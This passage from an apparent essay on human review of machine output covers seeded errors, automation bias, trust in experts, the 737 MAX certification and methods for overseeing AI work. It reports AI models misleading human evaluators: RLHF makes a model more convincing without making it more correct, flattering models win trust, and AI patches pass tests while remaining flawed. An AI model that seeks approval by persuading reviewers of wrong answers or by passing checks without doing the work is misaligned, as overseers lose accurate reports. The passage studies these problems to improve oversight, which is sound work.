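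Seeded errors are a more practical solution. The employer makes the machine's output wrong on a random share *s* of items and pays a bonus *b* for each one the reviewer corrects. The reviewer cannot tell which items are seeded, so each unit of effort on any item adds *sb* to expected pay, and the reviewer chooses *e* = *sb* regardless of the machine's own error rate *p*. Seeding 5% of items with a bonus of 10 gives *e* = 0.5. The reviewer then catches half the seeded errors, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per item at any *p*.

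The employer also has to prepare the seeds and remove the ones that reviewers miss. At *p* = 0.002, seeds outnumber real errors by about 25 to one. If even one missed seed in 25 were left in, seeding would add as many errors as the review prevents.

The scheme weakens if reviewers can recognise seeds. If they spot a third of them at a glance, the chance that any other item is a seed falls from 5% to 3.4%, and effort on ordinary work drops from 0.5 to 0.34. If they could recognise every seed, they would have no reason to check anything else. Yin and colleagues suggest seeding with the machine's own past mistakes, which look like any other output.

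They also assume that the reviewer earns the bonus by producing the right answer. If the reviewer can only approve or refuse, the employer would also have to deduct something for false alarms, as in a ceiling test. The evidence for the scheme is theoretical so far, since Yin and colleagues tested it on simulated reviewers who respond to pay as assumed in the model.

### Schedule breaks and rotation

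Breaks are easy to provide, and a half-hour rest fully restored the performance of Mackworth's observers. Breaks suit work in which signals are brief and the reviewer cannot control the pace. The results for mammograms and permission prompts suggest that the benefit is less certain when reviewers set their own pace.

Rotation gives reviewers a different task instead of a rest. It should help if monotony is the problem, but moving someone from one queue of rare errors to another offers little relief. Rotation also takes time, because each reviewer has to pick up where the last one left off. An organisation can test either rest or rotation by comparing how many seeded errors its reviewers catch with and without it.

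### Make reviewers answerable for accuracy

An employer who cannot fine reviewers can still hold them accountable for their mistakes. This idea developed from research on how people monitor things with a machine's help. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simple flight task that included watching gauges and reporting their position on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The events were easy to notice, but many students stopped looking for them when they had the aid, which makes this a clear case of failure through tedium.

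The aid also gave six wrong instructions. On average the students followed 3.92 of them, even though Skitka had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. The aid was still worth having, because students who used it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

Skitka's students underrated the aid. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when people overrate an AI. In the model, a better AI always improves joint performance if people judge it accurately, but if they overrate it, they may cut their effort so much that a better AI makes joint performance worse over some range. Telling reviewers the machine's true error rate is an easy remedy for overrating, but it would have shown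 Skitka's students that the aid was better than they thought.

In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability as a remedy. People held accountable for accuracy, or for overall performance, made fewer errors of both kinds. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance, but notes that most research on accountability concerns people working with other people. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a smaller experiment, in which 52 students used an aid to identify targets in simulated combat. The students made more errors when the aid was 60% reliable than when it was 80% reliable, but accountability removed the difference.

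Results with professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, gave professional pilots of highly automated aircraft a set of flight scenarios and varied whether they had to account for their performance. This made no significant difference to how well they did, perhaps because professional pilots already feel accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more. Feeling accountable may have led them to check, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

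*Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, distinguishes accountability (an obligation to explain and justify a decision) from responsibility (a duty to carry out a task). People may feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a machine, much as they do with colleagues. A signature alone does not fix this, since Jeffrey Stephan swore to his foreclosure affidavits and for years nobody asked him how he had checked them.

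Accountability for results has the same weakness as pay for accuracy. As the machine's errors become rarer, a careless reviewer is less likely to have to explain one. An organisation can avoid this by picking items at random and asking reviewers to explain how they checked them, whether or not anything went wrong. It should ask about refusals as well as approvals, or reviewers will protect themselves by refusing too often.

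### Ask for a judgement before showing the machine's

Seeing the machine's answer first can mislead people who know the subject well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

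Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it.

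| Design | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% (same questions) | Not applicable |
| Immediate suggestion and explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately scored 41 percentage points lower than people with no AI. The forcing designs cut that gap to 22 points without lowering overall accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing designs, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer first works better than a simple delay.

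Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the order more directly. In the first of their two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI gave a correct assessment for two cases and a wrong one for the last. About half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the rest saw the assessment first. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them before judging. Agudo and colleagues also cite an experiment on pretrial release by Green and Chen, in which people were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's estimate and then predicted again.

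These participants were members of the public who judged only a few cases, so the experiments can't show whether the benefit lasts in a job with hundreds of decisions a day. A tired reviewer could enter a quick guess just to see the machine's answer.

Users may dislike the extra step. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. In the meal experiment, participants found the forcing designs more complex, but they were not significantly less willing to use the system frequently (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78).

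The larger drawback is time, because someone who forms an independent judgement on every item does much of the work that the machine was supposed to take over. That may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis or a prison sentence, but for routine work an organisation might require independent judgements only on a random sample.

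## What happens when reviewers cannot judge the work

Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the machine's answer helps only if they can form one. The research manager who has to approve a proof in unfamiliar mathematics could write down a verdict first, but it would be a guess. She still has to approve or refuse, so she will probably judge the proof by what she can see, which might include how clearly it reads, how long it is, who or what produced it, and whether it passed any automatic checks.

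### What reviewers look at instead

It is often reasonable to rely on these cues when the author is a person. Someone who writes fluently about a subject and cites relevant work has usually studied it, because bluffing convincingly takes effort. A language model can easily produce fluent prose and neat references even when its claims are false, so the same cues are weaker evidence that its work is correct.

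When reviewers cannot judge the work itself, they may rely on other signs of quality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which automatically check small parts of a program. They also treated an AI agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Experts are especially likely to rely too heavily on AI just outside their own specialism, for example when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in a new language.

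| Cue | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, confident prose | The author or model can write about the subject | Whether the claims are true |
| Citations | There may be published work on the point | Whether the sources exist and support the claim |
| Length and detail | The work covers many points | Whether any of them is wrong |
| Credentials or a high test score | The author or model did well on earlier work | Whether this work is similar enough |
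| Passing tests | The work handles the cases tested | How it handles the rest |

Tests are the best of these cues because their results depend on the content of the work. But a reviewer who cannot read the code is unlikely to know which cases the tests leave out. The silent defects in the experiment with 36 programmers all passed the automatic checks.

A reviewer can rely on such cues and still work hard. The manager might open every reference, rerun every check, spend a week on the proof and send back two pages of comments on its notation. Anyone who monitored her reading time or counted her comments would conclude that she had reviewed the proof carefully.

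### Why more time may not help

Suppose a reviewer has the knowledge to recognise a share *k* of the errors in a document. In each ten minutes of searching, they find about 63% of the recognisable errors that they have not yet found. After *t* minutes, their detection rate is

*k* × (1 − exp(−*t*/10)).

| Time spent | Knows enough to recognise 90% of errors | Knows enough to recognise 20% of errors |
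|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 57% | 13% |
| 30 minutes | 86% | 19% |
| 60 minutes | 90% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 90% | 20% |

The model is a simplification, but it shows why a longer deadline can waste money. Extending the review from ten minutes to an hour raises the share of errors caught by 33 percentage points for the first reviewer and seven for the second. More time after that helps neither reviewer, and the second still misses four errors in five.

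More time does help if the reviewer uses it to learn the subject, which raises *k*. The manager could probably follow the proof after a few years of study, but her company needs a decision this month.

### When it is rational to trust an expert

John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people should often believe things they cannot check at all. Someone who lacks the evidence for a claim can still have good reason to think that an expert has it, and may end up with worse beliefs by insisting on working everything out alone. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig pointed out that a major physics experiment may involve thirty to fifty physicists, none of whom is competent to carry out more than a few of the operations.

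Hardwig's argument supports the manager's decision to trust a good mathematician. But if she approves the proof because she trusts its author, her approval is not a check on the proof. It adds no evidence beyond the author's word, so a company that counts both is counting the same evidence twice.

Hardwig described the layperson's trust as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have other reasons for thinking that the expert is reliable. He considered a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree, and who has no chance of becoming an expert in time. He listed five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

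| Evidence | How it can help | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert may rebut every point while the other cannot reply | The novice cannot assess most of the premises, and a polished speaker can seem better informed |
| Agreement from other experts | Independent experts are less likely to make the same mistake | They may simply be following one another |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | People who know the field have assessed the expert | They may share the expert's mistakes |
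| Interests and biases | An expert with a reason to mislead deserves less trust | Both experts may have one, or a bias may affect the whole field |
| Track record | Repeated success is hard to achieve by luck | The novice often cannot find out what the record is |

Goldman allowed that quick, smooth replies in an argument might suggest that the speaker knows the subject well, but called this kind of sign tenuous because debaters and witnesses can be coached. This sign is even weaker with a language model, which replies quickly and smoothly to almost any objection.

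He used probability theory to show when agreement counts. Suppose expert X believes a claim *H*. By Bayes' rule, the novice should multiply the odds on *H* by

P(X believes *H*, if *H* is true) / P(X believes *H*, if *H* is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again by

P(Y believes *H*, if X does and *H* is true) / P(Y believes *H*, if X does and *H* is false).

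If X believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the first fraction is 4, and a novice who started at 50% should be 80% confident after learning that X believes the claim. If Y is equally reliable, reaches a view independently and also believes the claim, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction is 1 and the novice should stay at 80%, no matter how many such followers there are. The same applies to asking several copies of one AI model, to the extent that they make the same mistakes.

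To illustrate how interests may bias research, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the papers sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a good reason to be cautious about company-sponsored research, although companies may also have chosen to sponsor studies of more promising drugs.

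Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence of whether to trust them. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the prediction was right. A car owner who cannot diagnose a fault can still see that the car runs after the repair. Track records help only when outsiders can eventually see the results. A manager may never discover a false step in a proof, and a safety claim about a rare accident may look correct for years. An AI model's record on tasks people can check is also uncertain evidence of how it will perform on tasks they can't.

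Goldman concluded that the novice's position is difficult but not hopeless. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem, though it agrees with him that novices are unlikely to settle a dispute between experts by assessing the issue themselves. Many reviewers are worse off than Goldman's novice because they see only one piece of work and have no rival expert to point out its faults.

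### Buying services the customer cannot judge

Economists study a similar problem in markets for credence goods, which are services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Many repairs and medical treatments are examples. The seller usually both diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. Sellers can take advantage of the buyer by overtreating (providing more than the buyer needs), undertreating (providing too little to solve the problem), or overcharging (billing for work they did not do).

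Suppose a minor car repair costs the garage €20 and sells for €50, while a major one costs €60 and sells for €120. A customer arrives with a minor fault:

| What the garage does | Customer pays | Garage's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the minor repair and charges for it | €50 | €30 |
| Does the major repair and charges for it (overtreatment) | €120 | €60 |
| Does the minor repair and charges for the major one (overcharging) | €120 | €100 |

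The car runs afterwards in all three cases, so the customer has no obvious reason to complain. Undertreatment is easier to notice because the fault remains or returns.

For *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers with a known fault to repair shops. The average bill was about €70, but it was more than 80% higher when the shop learned that an insurer would pay. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and overcharging for working time. The researchers could detect this because they knew the fault in advance, as a tester knows where the seeded errors are.

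Customers were equally able to judge the repair in both conditions, and only the shops' expectations about who would pay differed. In a survey, repair shops mainly attributed the higher bills to insured customers caring less about keeping costs down. So when customers cannot check the work, its quality and price may depend heavily on the seller's incentives, which is why economists study remedies such as liability and second opinions.

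### The Boeing 737 MAX

Passengers cannot judge whether an aircraft is safe, so a regulator does it for them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It did so repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

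The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to a unit of Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, an account of a 2020 government report, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans by late 2013 and all 91 by March 2017. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, notes that most regulators delegate such work. The panel considered this safe in principle if the regulator stays sufficiently involved.

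Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only at high speeds and to move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, it extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. FAA test pilots learned of the change, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment said he did not know about the increased power when he recommended delegating approval to Boeing.

The official who agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not know about the system's redesign either. Boeing's request reached him about three hours after its managers approved the redesign, according to a 2020 report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot who sent the request knew about the redesign.

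In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the condition "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the result in internal documents but never told the FAA, because no specific rule required it to. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since emphasising that it was new might have "greater certification and training impact".

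The documents the FAA did receive were hard to use. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the description of MCAS scattered across several of them, and details had gone to disconnected groups within the FAA. Boeing had not updated the certification plans to cover the low-speed version of MCAS, so even a close reading would not have revealed it. Several FAA engineers said they did not see a full picture of how MCAS worked until January 2019, after the first crash.

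The FAA may not have been able to judge some of Boeing's work. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new engineers with limited experience of airworthiness. The FAA also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

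One of Boeing's assumptions shows why that specialism mattered. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS fault within four seconds, a figure it took from FAA guidance for test pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in that time and reach the 2.5-degree limit in just over nine seconds.

The panel found no studies to support the guidance. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to events they expected. Even a careful reviewer who compared Boeing's assumption with the guidance would have found nothing wrong. A human-factors specialist might have challenged the assumption without confidential information from Boeing.

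| Gap | Type | What might have closed it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer did not know about the 2.5-degree limit | Information | Boeing or the FAA test pilots telling him |
| The FAA did not know about the ten-second test | Information | A duty to disclose such results |
| Several documents each described part of MCAS | Mainly information | One complete description, though an expert might have put the parts together |
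| Nobody challenged the four-second assumption | Mainly expertise | A human-factors specialist |
| Few experienced engineers oversaw Boeing | Expertise and time | More senior staff |

Missing information seems to have mattered more than missing technical insight. The panel believed that if FAA technical staff had known the details, they would probably have required a special analysis of MCAS, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface pilots use to raise the nose. But the panel reached this view after two crashes had revealed the fault, so nobody can be sure that the FAA's engineers would have found it in 2016. The panel also thought that some engineers may have lacked technical insight because they had been left out of the work.

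An audit that only checked whether the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules would not have found the problem. AVweb's *Committee Finds Proper Process Followed In MAX Certification* reports that a government advisory committee judged the FAA's procedures effective overall. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General agreed in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but found that limitations in the process had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

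The FAA changed its approach when it reviewed the redesigned aircraft. It decided itself whether the design changes met the rules instead of delegating those decisions to Boeing, according to HSToday, a security news site. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the agency also appointed an independent team of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the new MCAS. Making the decisions itself gave the FAA more direct access to information, and the team added expertise.

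### Training AI on human approval

An AI model can become good at getting past reviewers without anyone hiding anything from them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they rate highly more common. If the raters cannot see an error, training does not discourage it, and may even encourage it if it makes the answer more persuasive.

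In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Some of the faulty programs passed all the tests the evaluators had written.

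The time limit makes the cause harder to identify, because the experiment did not measure how many of the missed errors the evaluators would have found if they had been given an hour.

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct rather than for winning approval. It gave more correct answers, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, training had rewarded only the final answer, so the model's explanations were often unconvincing and people tended to say they were unsure. On the programs, people became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct. A company that chose between the two training methods by approval rate could therefore pick the less accurate model.

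Later research suggests the problem extends beyond hurried evaluators. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that flattering models endorse what users say more often than other people would, and that users prefer and trust these models more. In another study, users gave favourable ratings to real conversations with Claude in which their beliefs, values or actions had become less aligned with reality. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poor human oversight produces poor training data for later models. These studies show that approval can be a bad guide to quality, but they don't show whether users could have noticed the problems by looking harder.

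### Judging proposals for AI safety research

Research proposals are hard to review, even for specialists, because nobody yet knows the results. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models could choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be from about 50% to 69%.

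The 77% measures how often people agree with the experts' labels, which may differ from how often they choose the better proposal. If the labels are correct with probability *a*, a reviewer is correct with probability *h*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because each pair has only two options. The same agreement rates are therefore consistent with quite different levels of accuracy:

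| Accuracy of the labels | Human accuracy implied by 77% agreement | Model accuracy implied by 60% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 84% | 63% |
| 80% | 95% | 67% |

If the labels contain independent mistakes, the agreement rate understates how good the reviewers are. But specialists who trained together may share mistaken ideas about what makes research promising. They could then agree 77% of the time and still predict poorly which proposals would work, for the same reason that agreement among Goldman's followers adds no evidence. Some disagreement may also be harmless, because two proposals can be almost equally good.

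Measuring agreement with experts is still useful, because a model that often disagrees with them is a poor substitute for them, whether or not they are right. To test whether the experts can judge proposals, researchers could carry out both projects in each pair and compare the results with the labels. Using old proposals with known results would take less work, as long as the reviewers have not heard how they turned out.

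## Checking work that is beyond the reviewer

The research manager cannot learn a new branch of mathematics in a month, but she can replace the question she cannot answer with an easier one, such as whether a computer or an independent mathematician accepts the proof. Most remedies for an incomprehension failure work roughly this way. The easier question still takes some judgement, though, and the remedy fails if the reviewer lacks that too.

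### Machine checks: tests and formal proof

The machine check that takes the least effort is a test, which runs the work on chosen cases and compares the results with known answers. A reviewer can use tests without understanding the code, but somebody has to choose cases that would expose a fault. SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 real programming problems, comes with tests that people screened for fairness. Other researchers later wrote stricter tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that of 14,446 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) that passed the original tests, 2,682 (18.6%) failed the stricter ones.

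*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing patches written by AI agents from 2024 and 2025.

A formal proof can cover every case at once. Someone writes the claim and the argument for it in a precise language, and a program checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly use a program called Lean. Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much labour for everyday use. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how tightly spheres can be packed, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

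An even larger project followed in October. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, and the classification theorem lists all of them, including 26 sporadic groups that fit no general family. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The formalization had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places. The most serious problem was in a published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their proof takes a different route there.

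People no longer have to follow this proof to know that it is valid. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and a person still has to confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians mean by the classification. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard estimates that the statement's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, or one line for every 7,700 lines of proof. However, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

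Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition left a real simple group off the list, the statement would be false and the proof would have failed. But a definition that is too loose would add groups to the list. The theorem would then be weaker but still true, and Lean would accept the proof.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A short Lean version that refers to "natural numbers" looks correct, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous.

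*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for such mistakes in five collections of formal problems used to test AI. One problem had contradictory conditions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a system could prove the result without doing the intended mathematics. Lean also treats 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and 2/0 as 0, so a formula can look right but mean something else. Automated checks on about 10,000 problems flagged 4,833 possible faults and confirmed 398. The same problem may be counted more than once because the researchers included several versions of each collection.

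Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main one. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code among the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a statement's name can also mislead, since anyone can write a complicated formula and call it "TheRiemannHypothesis".

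A correct formal statement also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. Such a mismatch matters to anyone who wants to reuse the written argument, but a reader who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the written proof, provided the formal statement is right.

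AI can help compare a formal statement with the original, but not yet dependably. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 197 such comparisons from 18 projects, and the best model got 82.7% right. An AI model also supplied the reference answers, except where it was unsure and a person decided. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports that in a project on statistical learning, three wrong statements passed several rounds of the AI's own review before a person found counterexamples. *M2F* (2026) relies on a human audit of every statement because an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote it. Software can shorten the audit. Qiu and colleagues describe a project on random motion in which a tool reduced 227 linked definitions and results to 14 that a person needed to check.

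Ordinary software has the same weak point. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications, which state exactly what the code must do, for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. About a quarter of the AI patches that passed every test turned out to be flawed. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification, it solved 95.1% of the problems instead of 85.0%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than with none, usually because the specification covered only some of the required behaviour. Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit, but their reported failure rates of 51% for solved problems and 92% for unsolved ones would put the pass rate below half.

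The manager could commission a formal version of her proof, but she would need someone who reads Lean to compare the formal statement with the original. That person should also run the check independently and list everything the proof assumes, because a proof can pass the check by assuming its conclusion. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let at least three faulty AI proofs through. The manager also has to decide whether the theorem is the one her product depends on, which only someone who knows the product can judge.

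In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), a postdoctoral mathematician trusts results checked in Lean but calls that trust basically an appeal to authority. That is fair, and the manager would still be trusting something she can't assess. But Lean applies the same rules to every author and has no stake in whether her company goes ahead.

### Dividing the work

The ward manager could check a rota line by line without being able to devise one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study when small checks like these justify accepting a claim that the reviewer could not assess as a whole. In their scheme, the reviewer asks the AI for details and checks them one at a time, accepting the claim once enough checks pass and rejecting it if one fails or time runs out. Without the time rule, the AI could win approval by wearing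 the reviewer down.

The number of checks needed depends on how the errors are spread. A reviewer who inspects 59 random entries in a schedule of 500 has at least a 95% chance of finding a mistake if 5% of the entries are wrong. If only one entry is wrong, the chance is 12%. Random sampling works poorly for proofs because a single false step can invalidate the whole proof, so somebody has to check every step.

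When a reviewer checks work in small steps, the reviewer's mistakes add up. If a sound proof has 100 steps and the reviewer correctly passes each one 99% of the time, independently, the whole proof passes only 37% of the time. With ten larger parts and the same reliability, it would pass 90% of the time, but larger parts are harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues prove that small checks can work better than a single large one if they are sufficiently easier, but they tested the scheme only with AI reviewers, so nobody knows how reliably people would use it. They also cite earlier experiments in which each person saw one step of an argument. People caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

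Errors can also come from how the work is divided. Suppose one engineer shows that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes as long as the temperature stays above −10 °C, and another shows that traffic never exceeds 40 tonnes. Both reports are correct, but the bridge may still fail in colder weather, and a reviewer who reads only one report cannot detect the problem.

| How the division hides an error | What somebody has to check |
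|---|---|
| One part holds only under a condition, and another part uses the result without it | Whether each condition holds wherever the result is used |
| A part proves something weaker than the whole requires | What the whole argument needs from each part |
| Two parts each rely on the other | The order in which the parts depend on one another |
| Every part relies on something outside the division | Whether anyone has tested that assumption |

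*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) includes a list for auditing a long AI-written proof. The list covers similar faults, such as extra conditions, weakened conclusions and helper results that stand in for the real theorem. *FaithSieve* (2026) warns that translating individual steps into formal language may drop an assumption or reverse an implication, so the machine checks a different step from the one in the argument.

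Lean catches missing conditions and circular reasoning within a single formal proof because it checks how the parts fit together, but it cannot check anything outside the proof. Ma and colleagues, for example, prove new code correct on the assumption that the older functions it uses behave as described. They test these descriptions with many inputs, but the tests missed a case in a quarter of the patches.

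Dividing the work therefore requires people who can judge the parts and at least one person who can judge how they fit together. The ward manager can do both for the rota. Dividing the proof would help the research manager much less, since she may be no better at judging one line than the whole.

### AI critics

A second AI system can look for faults and report them to the reviewer. In the main experiment by Shen and colleagues, three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 AI-written patches to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but the researchers judged 55 to be wrong. The models could read the code and run their own tests, and each reviewed every patch at three levels of effort.

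| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku | 78% | 51% |

Across all settings, the models rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones. Opus cost about nine cents per review, so a company could afford to have it review every patch, but could not treat its approval as proof that a patch works. The patches were deliberately hard cases. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so some of the acceptances may have been reasonable. The researchers are connected with a company that makes an AI review tool, although the results do not favour such tools.

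When the critic rejected a wrong patch, it usually named the actual defect. This helps a human reviewer because a specific objection is often much easier to judge than the whole patch. If the objection is that the program crashes when a customer's name is blank, a non-programmer can test it by leaving the name blank, but they have no way to check a vague objection such as "the design is fragile."

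### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 for scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not evaluate unaided. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method assumes true claims are easier to defend than false ones, because each side has an incentive to find flaws in the other's case. A debater who lies has to keep the whole story consistent, while the opponent only has to expose one false point.

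For example, one system might falsely claim that a 200-page contract lets the buyer cancel. The honest system asks which clause says so, and once the other names one, the judge has to read only that clause instead of the whole contract. But not every dispute narrows like this. A dishonest system might construct an argument so long and tangled that its opponent cannot point to the faulty step, or the judge cannot understand the objection.

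*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgements by non-experts. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological topic, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Others consulted a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief, so initial accuracy was near or below the 50% expected from guessing.

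| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
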